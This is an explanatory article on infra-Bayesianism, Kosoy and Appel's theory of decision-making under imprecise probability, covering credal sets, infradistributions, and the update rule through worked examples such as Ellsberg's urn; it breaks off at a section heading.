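# Infra-Bayesianism: belief functions, ultracontributions and decisions under imprecise probability

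## What is infra-Bayesianism, and which problem is it meant to solve?

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of belief and choice that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020. An ordinary Bayesian agent holds a single probability distribution and chooses the course of action with the highest expected value under it. An infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of distributions (in the full theory, a set of somewhat more general measures) and ranks each course of action by its lowest expected value across the set. Kosoy and Appel designed the theory for agents in a world too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe. Learning theorists call this situation non-realizability, and ordinary Bayesian theory offers few guarantees there.

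### The Bayesian agent

In the standard model, an agent and its environment take turns. The agent takes an action, then the environment returns an observation. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for every history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation after every history that ends in an action. A utility function U scores histories. Many of the texts instead use a loss function, which is a utility function with the sign reversed.

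The agent does not know which environment it is in. It starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete environment μ, and a prior ζ that assigns the hypotheses weights summing to 1. After a history h, the agent conditions on h by multiplying each weight by μ(h), the probability of the observations in h under that hypothesis, and rescaling the weights to sum to 1.

ζ(μ | h) = ζ(μ) · μ(h) / Σ_ν ζ(ν) · ν(h)

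The Bayes-optimal policy is the one that maximises expected utility averaged over the prior, Σ_μ ζ(μ) · E_μ[U].

This procedure works well provided that the true environment has a positive weight in the prior, however small. The prior then contains a grain of truth, the setting is realizable, and a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins on the merging of opinions applies. As Brittany Gelb explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the policy it follows, though it may remain wrong about what other policies would have led to. If the true environment has weight zero, the theorem does not apply, and the weight stays zero whatever the evidence, because conditioning only multiplies it.

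Gelb uses an agent that watches a coin to show how much the results can then vary. The agent assumes that the flips are independent and that the coin has a fixed bias, with all biases equally likely. Conditioning then reduces to Laplace's rule of succession: after k heads in n flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin does have a fixed bias, the prediction converges to it. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, none of the agent's hypotheses fits, but the prediction settles at 1/2, the best approximation available. If the coin produces runs that double in length (1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on), the prediction never converges. After 7 flips the agent has seen 5 heads and puts the chance of another at 6/9, just before 8 tails in a row. After 31 flips it has seen 21 heads and puts the chance of another at 22/33, just before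 32 tails. The error does not shrink, and the agent takes longer to correct it each time.

### A world that contains the agent

Appel and Kosoy argue in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) that an agent in the real world cannot have the true environment on its list of hypotheses, however long the list is. The agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so each of them must be easier to compute than the agent itself. But the world contains the agent, and may contain other agents that are more complex still. A second argument is that a perfect model would lead to a paradox. An agent with a perfect model of the world, itself included, could look up its own next action and do something else. Gelb calls this limit irreflexivity and extends it to pairs of agents. If one agent, Omega, can model another, Bob, without any error, then Bob cannot model Omega without error, because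 his model would have to include Omega's perfect model of Bob.

In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), Kosoy described Bayesian agents as having a "dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple. Every hypothesis they consider is simple, so they assign probability 1 to the world being simple, even though it is not.

A reader of Gelb's post objected that a learner does not always need to simulate what it learns about. Suppose an unknown function labels graphs either with the size of their largest clique (a group of points that are all joined to one another) or with the size of their largest independent set (a group in which none are). Both sizes are very hard to compute in general, but the learner can identify the function with one query. For a graph in which every point is joined to every other, the first function returns the number of points and the second returns 1. The reply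 accepted the example but said it does not matter much. Nobody knows how to write down a list of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

Doing well across a broad list of environments does not guarantee that an agent will do even tolerably well outside it. David Matolcsi's *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism* (2023) gives a counterexample. An agent predicts a sequence of two symbols and does well whenever the sequence is produced by a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed number of internal states. The actual sequence has one symbol at every square-free position (a number not divisible by any square above 1) and the other symbol everywhere else. The agent's policy includes an exception that makes it guess the wrong symbol as long as the sequence so far matches this pattern. This barely affects its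 performance in any environment on the list, because no finite-state machine keeps up the pattern for long. In the actual environment, the agent is wrong every time, even at every fourth position, where the symbol is always the same. Matolcsi admits that there is no clear reason why a real agent would have this defect.

Some guarantees exist outside the realizable case. The best one Appel and Kosoy found for Bayesian inference, due to Shalizi, assumes an ergodic environment, roughly one that settles into a stationary statistical pattern. Kosoy considers that assumption too strong for realistic cases.

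### Credal sets and the urn

Infra-Bayesianism starts by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. An agent can be unsure how a fair coin will land and still assign heads a probability of 1/2. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, the agent assigns no probabilities to the possible outcomes.

The usual illustration goes back to Daniel Ellsberg's paper of 1961. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random. The chance of red is 1/3; the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. If t stands for the chance of black, every distribution that fits the description has the form

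P_t(red) = 1/3, P_t(black) = t, P_t(yellow) = 2/3 − t, with 0 ≤ t ≤ 2/3,

and the agent's belief is the set C of all of them. C is a credal set, meaning a closed convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that any mixture of two members is again a member. Closed means that the set includes its own boundary, so that a smallest value always exists. Strictly, sixty whole balls allow only 61 values of t, and C fills in the gaps between them. This changes no decision, because the expected value of a bet is linear in t and so reaches its minimum at one end of the range. The same holds in general, as Kosoy notes in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024): a set of distributions and its closed convex hull are equivalent for all practical purposes.

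The lower expectation of a quantity f is its smallest expected value over the set:

E_C[f] = min over P in C of E_P[f].

For bets that pay 1 if they win and 0 otherwise, the urn gives these values.

| The bet wins if the ball is | Expected value under P_t | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | t | 0, at t = 0 |
| black or yellow | t + (2/3 − t) = 2/3 | 2/3 |
| red or yellow | 1/3 + (2/3 − t) = 1 − t | 1/3, at t = 2/3 |

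Lower expectations do not add up the way probabilities do. A bet on black is worth 0, and by the same reasoning so is a bet on yellow, but a bet on black or yellow is worth 2/3, because the probabilities of the two colours always sum to 2/3.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option with the highest lower expectation. In the urn it favours red over black (1/3 against 0) and black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow (2/3 against 1/3). No single distribution yields both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than black, while the second requires black to be more probable than red, since yellow is in both options. A Bayesian who considers every number of black balls from 0 to 60 equally likely gives black a probability of 1/3 and is indifferent in both choices. Many experimental subjects do have the two preferences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise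 Probabilities* (2014), although some experiments suggest that the pattern is rarer than people usually suppose. Evidence of how people choose does not settle how an agent ought to choose, so maximin needs a separate justification.

### Laws that cover part of the world

In the urn example, the credal set represents ignorance about a single number. Infra-Bayesianism deals with non-realizability by using such sets to represent ignorance about nearly everything. For example, one hypothesis about a world that produces an infinite sequence of bits is that every even-numbered bit is 0. The corresponding credal set contains all distributions over infinite sequences that give this regularity probability 1. The set is convex, since a mixture of two such distributions also gives the regularity probability 1. The hypothesis doesn't constrain the odd-numbered bits, so the set includes distributions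 under which they are coin flips, the binary digits of π, or a sequence that no computer could generate.

An agent with this belief judges each bet by its lower expectation. A bet that the second bit is 0 has lower expectation 1. A bet on either value of the first bit has lower expectation 0, because some members of the set make that bit 1 for certain and others make it 0 for certain. The agent will therefore stake a good deal on the even bits and nothing on the odd ones.

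In the interview, Filan asked Kosoy why the agent shouldn't average over the set, as a Bayesian would, and use the result. She answered that the average is again a single distribution, with definite predictions about the odd-numbered bits. Any distribution the agent can work with also has bounded complexity, so averaging would commit the agent to a simple account of the part of the world it had no account of.

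An infra-Bayesian agent normally has many such hypotheses, which later texts call laws, and a prior over them. With laws C₁, C₂, … and weights ζ₁, ζ₂, …, it values a policy at Σ_i ζ_i · min over P in C_i of E_P[U], the weighted average of its worst-case expected utilities under each law. The requirement on the hypotheses is now much weaker, because the true environment only has to belong to one of the sets rather than be listed as a hypothesis itself. That set must also be narrow enough to be useful. The set of all distributions always contains the true environment, but it gives the agent no reason to take any bet that could lose. Learning theory addresses how fast an agent can learn which law holds and what performance this guarantees.

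The even bits illustrate the idea well, but they do not show that Bayesianism fails. Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) cites a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian method whose prior covers all computable sequences and favours simple ones. When the even bits are always 0, Solomonoff induction learns to predict them, whatever the odd bits are. Nobody knows whether it still succeeds if the even bits are only probably 0. The infra-Bayesian agent has the regularity among its hypotheses from the start, so its ability to represent the regularity does not depend on such a theorem.

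The part of the world that an agent leaves open may also contain an opponent. In Gelb's main example, there are two yes-or-no questions, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Omega, who is good at predicting both the answers and Bob's bets, picks one question to ask Bob. Bob may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob is a Bayesian with one joint distribution over the answers and Omega's pick. Under any such distribution, one answer to the question he is asked has probability at least 1/2, so a bet on it seems to be worth at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05, and Bob bets. But he would get both questions right only a quarter of the time. In all other cases Omega can ask him one that he will get wrong, so his actual expectation is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.475 a round.

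Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian, and her belief is the set of all the joint distributions that Bob might have chosen from. For every plan that involves betting, this set contains a distribution in which Omega asks the questions that the plan gets wrong. Every such plan therefore has a negative lower expectation, and Ingrid declines because declining is worth 0. A Bayesian with a suitable model of the opponent could also decline. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explain Ellsberg's urn by arguing that people suspect whoever offers a bet has some advantage, and that a game with precise probabilities can reproduce their caution. Unlike Ingrid, Bob would need such a model of Omega to decline.

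### Origins

The idea of representing beliefs as sets is older than infra-Bayesianism. The philosopher Isaac Levi introduced the term credal set and developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, and Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) became one of the standard foundations of the field of imprecise probability. In economics, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler studied agents that judge each option by its worst case over a set of priors, and in 1993 they published a rule for updating such beliefs that is equivalent to the infra-Bayesian one. Kosoy told Filan that she had read little of this literature when she had the idea, and that the main novelty was connecting imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory, which studies agents that learn by acting. The mathematics also goes beyond credal sets. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform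 Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) points out that the theory's basic objects include an additive constant alongside the probabilities.

Kosoy and Appel (who posts as Diffractor) published their introduction to infra-Bayesianism on 26 August 2020 and the first two instalments of the theory the next day. They say that Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, and that Appel fleshed out the proofs and wrote the text. The work belongs to Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which looks for mathematical guarantees about learning agents as part of research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. In November 2021 Kosoy added infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which an agent's beliefs are about the physical world and the computations that run in it, and the agent's own inputs and outputs have no special status. The 2020 notation is now obsolete,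 and the introduction refers newcomers to Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series that began in 2025.

The additive constants let an agent update a belief without contradicting its earlier plans. Functions from policies to such beliefs describe worlds that respond to the agent's policy, and the results on learning apply to this setting. Infra-Bayesian physicalism uses a mirror image of these belief sets, called ultracontributions. It applies an operation called the bridge transform to them to work out which computations a world runs and what an agent that cares about those computations should do.

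## What is an infra-Bayesian belief, mathematically?

Credal sets were enough for the examples of the urn and the even bits. The general theory adds two numbers to each distribution in a belief, a scale and a constant. Appel and Kosoy call the combination an affine measure, or a-measure.

Let X be the set of possible outcomes. In most applications an outcome is a complete history, but two outcomes, heads and tails, are enough to show nearly everything in this section. A utility function f gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1. An a-measure is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over X, and λ and b are numbers no smaller than 0. It values f at

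λ · E_μ[f] + b.

With λ = 1 and b = 0, this is ordinary expected utility. Suppose instead that an agent has a 50% chance of playing a game whose outcomes follow μ, and gets a utility of 0.3 if the game does not take place. The a-measure is then (0.5μ, 0.15). If the agent expects a utility of 0.8 from the game, the total is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.55. The scale λ is the weight of the part of the world that is still open, and the constant b is the value the agent gets however that part turns out. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* uses the constant this way, to hold the value of branches of the history that observation has ruled out. The scale can also exceed 1, as an example below shows, and then it can't be interpreted as a probability.

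A belief is a set B of such pairs, and it values f at the lowest value that any member gives:

E_B[f] = min over (λμ, b) in B of (λ · E_μ[f] + b).

In texts on the theory, Murphy is an imagined adversary who picks the worst member after seeing f. Murphy is only a way of talking about the minimum in this formula.

### Signed measures

Two different sets of a-measures can match in the value they give every utility function, and a theory of belief should treat such sets as one belief. With two outcomes, an a-measure can be written as (x, y; b), where x is the mass on heads, y the mass on tails and b the constant. For example, (0.6, 0.4; 0) is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, and (0.5, 0.4; 0.1) is the same coin with 0.1 of the mass on heads turned into guaranteed value. The second a-measure never gives a lower value than the first, because heads is worth at most 1. Adding the second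 to a belief that contains the first therefore doesn't change the value of any utility function.

The difference between the two pairs is (−0.1, 0; 0.1), which has a negative mass on heads and so is not an a-measure. To describe everything that can be added to a member of a belief without lowering the value it gives any utility function, Appel and Kosoy allow signed measures, which may give negative mass to some outcomes. A signed affine measure, or sa-measure, is a pair (m, b) of a signed measure m and a constant b at least as large as the total negative mass in m. The worst case is a utility function that is 1 wherever m is negative and 0 elsewhere. The constant is large enough to offset even this case, so an sa-measure never gives a utility function a value below 0.

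A reader of the original text asked why the theory needs signed measures when a later condition restricts the important points to ordinary a-measures. Appel answered that without signed measures there is no clean way to say "add every point that changes nothing". He also said that he and Kosoy had changed their minds roughly three times about which points to add.

### The conditions on an infradistribution

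An infradistribution is a set of sa-measures that meets seven conditions. The first is that the set is not empty, since otherwise there is nothing to take the minimum over.

The set must also be closed, as a credal set is. Adding the limits of its sequences changes no value, because a pair's value varies continuously with the pair. The theory defines these limits using the weak topology, in which measures converge when the expected values of all continuous functions converge. Two distributions over histories are close in this topology if they agree for a very long time and then diverge. They can be as far apart as possible in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The weak topology suits an agent without an exact model of the world, since a hypothesis can be close to the truth by being accurate for a long stretch.

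As with credal sets, making the set of pairs convex does not change its worst-case value. The value of a mixture of two pairs is the same mixture of their values, so it is at least the smaller of the two.

The fourth condition, upper completeness, requires that if the set contains a pair, it also contains the sum of that pair and any sa-measure. Appel and Kosoy proved that including these sums in a non-empty closed convex set adds exactly the points that can be added without changing the value of any utility function. Two different sets that are closed, convex and upper complete therefore give different values to at least one utility function.

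Completion makes the set infinitely large, but only its minimal points affect values. A minimal point is one that cannot be written as another point of the set plus a non-zero sa-measure. Every point is a minimal point plus some sa-measure (possibly zero), so it is worth at least as much as that minimal point under every utility function. The minimal points also identify the belief, since two closed convex sets with different minimal points give different values to some utility function f. A program can store just the corners of the set of minimal points.

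The remaining conditions deal with the minimal points and the scale of values. The fifth requires that no minimal point has negative mass anywhere, so signed measures appear only in the padding. Rescaling then works much as it does for ordinary probabilities, without the problem that a signed measure may be impossible to rescale to a total of 1.

The sixth condition limits the scales λ of the minimal points, largely because many of the proofs need these points to lie in a compact set. It excludes, for example, the belief over a single outcome that values a utility of x at √x. The minimal points of this belief are the pairs with scale λ and constant 1/(4λ) for every λ ≥ 1/2, so their scales have no upper limit. The belief's value changes arbitrarily fast near x = 0. At x = 0, the values of the pairs approach 0 as λ grows but never reach it, so the belief's value there is a greatest lower bound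 rather than a minimum. Appel and Kosoy call a belief that meets the sixth condition bounded. Their general definition replaces the limit on λ with a weaker requirement, that values are uniformly continuous in f, which the square root satisfies.

The last condition is normalisation. A probability distribution gives the constant function 0 an expected value of 0 and the constant function 1 an expected value of 1, and an infradistribution must do the same. For the pairs this means that the constants b of the minimal points come down to 0, or arbitrarily close to it, and that λ + b is never below 1 at a minimal point and equals 1 at some of them. A set that meets only the other conditions can usually be normalised by replacing each pair (m, b) with

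(m, b − E_B[0]) / (E_B[1] − E_B[0]).

Suppose a belief's minimal points are (0.3, 0.3; 0.2), (0.1, 0.2; 0.4) and the mixtures of the two. The function 0 has value 0.2, and the function 1 has value 0.7, the smaller of 0.8 and 0.7. Subtracting 0.2 from each constant and then dividing everything by 0.5, the difference between the two values, gives (0.6, 0.6; 0) and (0.2, 0.4; 0.4). The first has a scale of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

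The formula fails when E_B[0] = E_B[1]. This happens exactly when the only minimal point has the form (0, b). Every utility function then has expected value b, so nothing the agent does makes a difference. Bayesian conditioning fails in the same way on an event of probability 0.

Appel and Kosoy later adopted a version that assigns values to all bounded continuous functions, including those that go below 0 or above 1. A pair is nonnegative for every such function only if its measure is zero and its constant b is at least 0. Upper completion then amounts to raising constants, and the theory no longer uses signed measures. This version also allows outcome spaces such as the natural numbers or the real line, with an extra condition that keeps nearly all of the belief's weight within a compact set.

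### Sets and functionals

We can also describe an infradistribution without measures, by giving its value h(f) = E_B[f] for each utility function f. The function h is a functional, meaning that it takes functions as inputs and returns numbers. By the Legendre–Fenchel duality theorem for infradistributions, the set B and the functional h determine each other.

Going from the set to h means taking the minimum. The result is always concave, so h of a mixture of two utility functions is at least the same mixture of their separate values. It is monotone, meaning that h never falls when f rises, because the minimal points have no negative mass. It is continuous in the sense that the sixth condition requires, and it satisfies h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. Conversely, any functional with these properties comes from exactly one infradistribution, which consists of all the pairs that never value a function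 below h:

B = { (m, b) : m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f },

where m(f) is the integral of f under m. For a given m, the smallest constant that qualifies is the largest gap between h(f) and m(f).

The normalised belief above illustrates both directions. Writing H and T for the utilities of heads and tails, its functional is

h(f) = min(0.6H + 0.6T, 0.2H + 0.4T + 0.4).

A bet that pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails is worth 0.6 by either expression. The opposite bet is worth min(0.6, 0.8) = 0.6. We can also use h to recover the set. For the measure with mass 0.5 on each outcome, the smallest constant allowed is the largest gap between h(f) and 0.5H + 0.5T. This gap is 0.15, at H = 0.5 and T = 1, where h is 0.9 and the measure gives 0.75. The pair (0.5, 0.5; 0.15) therefore belongs to the set. It is not a minimal point, because it is the sum of another point in the set, (0.5, 0.55; 0.1), and the sa-measure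 (0, −0.05; 0.05). The other point is a mixture of three parts (0.6, 0.6; 0) and one part (0.2, 0.4; 0.4).

Under this belief, a sure utility of 0.5 has a value of min(0.6, 0.7) = 0.6. Because infradistributions are concave and have fixed values at 0 and 1, none can assign a sure utility between 0 and 1 a value below that utility, but a general infradistribution can assign it a higher one. Some of the narrower classes described below don't allow a higher value.

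As functionals, probability distributions differ from infradistributions mainly in being linear, which is why much of probability theory carries over, including products, conditional distributions and priors. Much of this groundwork already existed. Appel and Kosoy expected that their basic theorems about these sets were already known in convex analysis. For credal sets, *Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation* matches closed convex sets of distributions one-to-one with lower expectations, and relates this match to the functionals that Walley called coherent lower previsions. Infradistributions extend the match to sets whose members also have scales and constants.

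The functional has to cover utility functions, because the lowest probabilities of events contain too little information. The probabilities of all events fix every expected value for a single distribution, but *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* points out that the lowest probabilities do not fix every lowest expected value for a set of distributions. For example, consider two beliefs about three outcomes. The first is the convex hull of the distribution (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) and its five reorderings. The second is the convex hull of only (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), (1/2, 1/6, 1/3) and (1/3, 1/2, 1/6). Both give each outcome a lowest probability of 1/6 and each pair of outcomes a lowest probability of 1/2. But if the outcomes are worth 0, 1/2 and 1, in that order, the lowest expected value is 1/3 under the first belief and 5/12 under the second.

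### Mixture and union

An agent can combine two beliefs in two ways, depending on whether it has probabilities for them. Suppose someone is about to flip one of two coins, the first with a 0.2 chance of heads and the second with a 0.6 chance.

If the agent considers the two coins equally likely, it forms a weighted mixture. For general infradistributions H₁, H₂, … with weights ζ₁, ζ₂, …, the mixture contains every pair that is a weighted average of one member from each Hᵢ. Murphy can choose the member of each Hᵢ but cannot change the weights. The functional of the mixture is the average Σᵢ ζᵢ · hᵢ(f). When both coins' chances of heads are known exactly, Murphy has no choice to make, and the mixture is a single coin with a 0.4 chance of heads.

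If the agent has no probabilities for the two coins, it takes the convex hull of the union of the two beliefs, which leaves the choice of coin to Murphy. The functional is min(h₁(f), h₂(f)), and the belief contains every chance of heads from 0.2 to 0.6.

| Option | First coin | Second coin | Equal mixture | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on heads, 0 on tails | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0 on heads, 1 on tails | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
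| 0.5 either way | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that holds the mixture bets on tails, while one that holds the union prefers the sure 0.5. The last row also shows concavity. The agent gets a sure 0.5 by putting half a stake on each side. Under the union, the two bets are worth 0.2 and 0.4, an average of 0.3, but the combination is worth 0.5 because Murphy cannot pick a coin that is bad for both halves. Under the mixture, the average is already 0.5, so hedging gains nothing.

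The difference is larger when one of the beliefs is that a disaster will happen. Say an ordinary plan is worth 0.5 if a meteor misses and 0 if it hits, while spending the day on goodbyes is worth 0.4 if it misses and 0.01 if it hits. If the agent mixes the two beliefs and gives the strike a weight of 5%, the ordinary plan is worth 0.475 and the goodbyes 0.3805. If it takes the union instead, the plans are worth their worst cases, 0 and 0.01, so it chooses the goodbyes. If the goodbyes were also worth 0 in a strike, the union would make the agent indifferent between the plans. With the mixture, the strike would not affect the comparison, because a hypothesis under which the agent's choice makes no difference adds the same amount to the value of every option.

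The two operations can be nested. For example, the prior over laws in the previous section is a weighted mixture of beliefs, each of which lets Murphy choose how part of the world behaves.

Intersecting two beliefs combines their constraints. If one belief limits the chance of heads to between 0.2 and 0.6, and another limits it to between 0.5 and 0.9, their intersection limits it to between 0.5 and 0.6. A belief that the chance is exactly 0.2 contradicts a belief that it is exactly 0.6, so their intersection should be empty. It is not empty in the version restricted to utilities between 0 and 1, because upper completion adds the pair (0.6, 0.8; 0) to both sets. Upper completion adds no such pair in the version with all bounded functions, which Appel preferred partly because intersections behave better there.

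### Special classes

Restricting the minimal points gives narrower kinds of infradistribution. The table uses the version with all bounded functions, and in the table a is any nonnegative number and c is any constant.

| Class | Minimal points | Rule for h | What Murphy chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenous | b = 0 | h(af) = a·h(f) | a measure of total mass 1 or more |
| Cohomogenous | λ + b = 1 | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a·h(1 + f) | a distribution that applies with probability λ, with a utility of 1 otherwise |
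| C-additive | λ = 1 | h(c + f) = c + h(f) | a distribution and a bonus that comes with it |
| Crisp | λ = 1 and b = 0 | h(c + af) = c + a·h(f) | a distribution from a credal set |

Any two of the first three properties make an infradistribution crisp. The belief with minimal points (0.6, 0.6; 0) and (0.2, 0.4; 0.4) has none of the three. It is not cohomogenous because λ + b is 1.2 at its first point, and it is not homogenous because the constant b is above 0 at its second. Neither point has a scale λ of 1, so the belief also lacks the remaining property.

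Crisp infradistributions are the easiest to use over time, because rewards already received are a constant and a discount on future rewards is a factor, and both can be taken outside h. Homogenous infradistributions suit someone who accepts measures that are not probabilities but sees no meaning in a guaranteed bonus. In a cohomogenous infradistribution, λ is always a probability measure, and the constant can be read as the chance that the agent avoids the uncertain part entirely and gets the full utility of 1.

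An affine infradistribution is a crisp one whose credal set consists of all the distributions that satisfy some list of linear equations. ("Affine" refers to these equations, not to the constants, which are all 0.) The urn is an example, because the single equation P(red) = 1/3 defines its credal set. The law that the even bits are 0 is another. The union of the two coins is not affine, because keeping the chance of heads between 0.2 and 0.6 requires inequalities. With only two outcomes, an affine belief is either a single distribution or complete ignorance.

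The even-bits belief is also sharp, meaning that h(f) is the lowest value of f on some fixed compact set of outcomes, and Murphy picks the outcome from that set. The urn belief is not sharp, because Murphy cannot change the chance of red.

Which of these classes the theory needs is still unsettled. One argument for going beyond crisp beliefs is that updating a crisp infradistribution generally produces one that is not crisp, so an agent limited to credal sets could not represent its own later beliefs. This argument is weaker if, as Kosoy has suggested, good learning algorithms matter more in practice than a good update rule. She has said that infra-Bayesian physicalism seems to work better with cohomogenous infradistributions than with crisp ones, while her early work on learning pointed to the affine class. For the logic built on infradistributions, she noted that cohomogenous ones make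 the operation "and" continuous, while affine ones might allow efficient algorithms. On whether one class could serve all these purposes, she wrote, "Maybe some synthesis is possible, but at present I don't know."

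## How are these beliefs updated on evidence?

An ordinary Bayesian updates on evidence by conditioning a single probability distribution. The obvious extension to a credal set is to condition each distribution in the set separately. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (2025) lists this method, the generalised Bayes rule, among the classical ways to update credal sets. But an agent that updates this way and chooses by maximin can abandon a good plan when the situation it planned for arises.

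In the Ellsberg urn from earlier, the chance of drawing red is 1/3, black t and yellow 2/3 − t. Someone draws a ball and pays the agent 1 if it is yellow. Otherwise they announce that it is not yellow, and the agent bets on red or black for a prize of 1. The plan "bet black" pays on black and on yellow, so its expected payoff is 2/3 whatever t is. The plan "bet red" pays on red and on yellow, so its expected payoff is 1 − t, which could be as low as 1/3. Maximin therefore favours betting black.

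Now suppose the agent learns that the ball is not yellow and conditions each distribution on this. The chance of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + t), which ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the chance of black becomes t/(1/3 + t), which ranges from 0 to 2/3. The lower expectation is now 1/3 for a bet on red and 0 for a bet on black, so the agent switches to red, even though its plan already allowed for the ball not being yellow.

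The general reason, Kosoy told Filan, is that the best plan under maximin often hedges so that the agent does not do too badly in any branch of the future. An agent that conditions each distribution forgets the other branches, so it loses the hedge. In the urn, the payment on yellow protects the bet on black, because fewer black balls mean more yellow ones. Kosoy added that an agent with a credal set can still choose its whole policy at the start and follow it without updating. To update and still agree with that policy, it needs a more general kind of belief.

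### The update rule

The infra-Bayesian update rule takes two functions as inputs besides the belief. The function L gives the probability of the observation under each outcome. If the agent learns only that an event has happened, L is 1 on the event and 0 elsewhere. The function g gives the agent's utility in the outcomes that the evidence rules out, assuming the agent would have followed its plan there. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, g is the utility function over complete histories that the agent also uses to evaluate its policies.

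The update begins by changing each a-measure in the belief as follows:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

The measure λμL keeps only the mass that fits the evidence. The rule adds λμ((1 − L)g), the expected utility of the removed mass, to the constant. Appel and Kosoy call this step the raw update. The agent then normalises the resulting set.

The same rule for functionals is

h(f | L, g) = [h(Lf + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)] / [h(L + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)].

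Here f is a utility function defined on the outcomes that are still possible. The old belief assigns values only to functions defined on all outcomes, so the rule uses g for the outcomes that have been ruled out. It then shifts and rescales the results so that the constant functions 0 and 1 still have values 0 and 1.

In the urn, L is 1 on red and black and 0 on yellow, and g is 1 on yellow. The raw update is linear, so it is enough to update the two ends of the credal set. With masses in the order red, black, yellow, these change as follows:

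- t = 0: (1/3, 0, 2/3; 0) becomes (1/3, 0; 2/3)
- t = 2/3: (1/3, 2/3, 0; 0) becomes (1/3, 2/3; 0)

A bet on black is worth 2/3 under both pairs. A bet on red is worth 1 under the pair from t = 0 and 1/3 under the other, so its lower expectation is 1/3. The set is already normalised. The agent still prefers black by the same margin as before the draw.

If a yellow ball would have paid nothing, both constants are 0. The function 1 is then worth only 1/3, at t = 0, so normalising multiplies every value by 3. A bet on red is now worth 1 and a bet on black 0. On this new scale, 1 is the most that a bet on the remaining outcomes can be worth, so the value of 1 for red does not mean that the agent is sure the ball is red. The two bets keep the order of the original plans, which were worth 1/3 and 0 in this version of the game.

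More generally, if a yellow ball would have paid c, a bet on red is worth 1/(1 + 2c) after the update and a bet on black is worth 2c/(1 + 2c).

| Payment on yellow | Red, after "not yellow" | Black, after "not yellow" | Plan "bet red", beforehand | Plan "bet black", beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3/4 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
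| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The case c = 1/2 also shows why credal sets are not general enough for this rule. The updated belief has corners (1/2, 0; 1/2) and (1/2, 1; 0). The first has a constant above 0 and the second has a total mass of 1.5, so neither is a probability distribution.

Suppose that a distribution P gives the observation a probability of 0.5 and a distribution Q gives it 0.01. Conditioning each distribution separately treats P and Q alike, although P made the observation fifty times as probable. The raw update keeps this difference in the scales, 0.5 and 0.01. With g = 0, both constants are 0, and the pair from Q gives every f a value of at most 0.01. That pair therefore determines nearly every lower expectation, even though Q made the observation less probable. With g = 1, the constants are 0.5 for P and 0.99 for Q. The pair from Q then gives every f a value of at least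 0.99, so the pair from P determines the lower expectation of every f whose conditional expectation under P is below 0.98.

*When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* names two other classical rules that correspond to these extremes. Take a credal set, an event L and a bet that pays 1 if A happens and 0 otherwise. Setting g = 0 gives the geometric rule, where the updated value of the bet is the lowest probability that A and L both happen, divided by the lowest probability of L. Setting g = 1 gives Dempster's rule, where the updated value is 1 minus the ratio of the highest probability that L happens without A to the highest probability of L. In the infra-Bayesian rule, the agent's own utilities determine g.

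The theory allows values of L between 0 and 1 partly because an infradistribution assigns values only to continuous functions. A function that is 1 on an event and 0 elsewhere is usually not continuous. It is continuous when the event is that a particular history has occurred so far, provided that the sets of possible actions and observations are finite. For other events, the agent can use a function L that falls gradually from 1 to 0.

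Values of L between 0 and 1 can also describe unreliable evidence. Suppose a sensor reports "not yellow" for every red or black ball, but also for a quarter of the yellow ones, so that L is 1/4 on yellow. The agent gets 1 if the sensor reports yellow. If the sensor reports "not yellow", the agent bets on red or black, and loses if the ball is yellow. A bet on black is then worth t + (3/4)(2/3 − t) = 1/2 + t/4, which is at least 1/2. A bet on red is still worth only 1/3 in the worst case. The sensor's possible error makes the bet on black less attractive, but the agent still chooses it.

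### Agreement with the earlier plan

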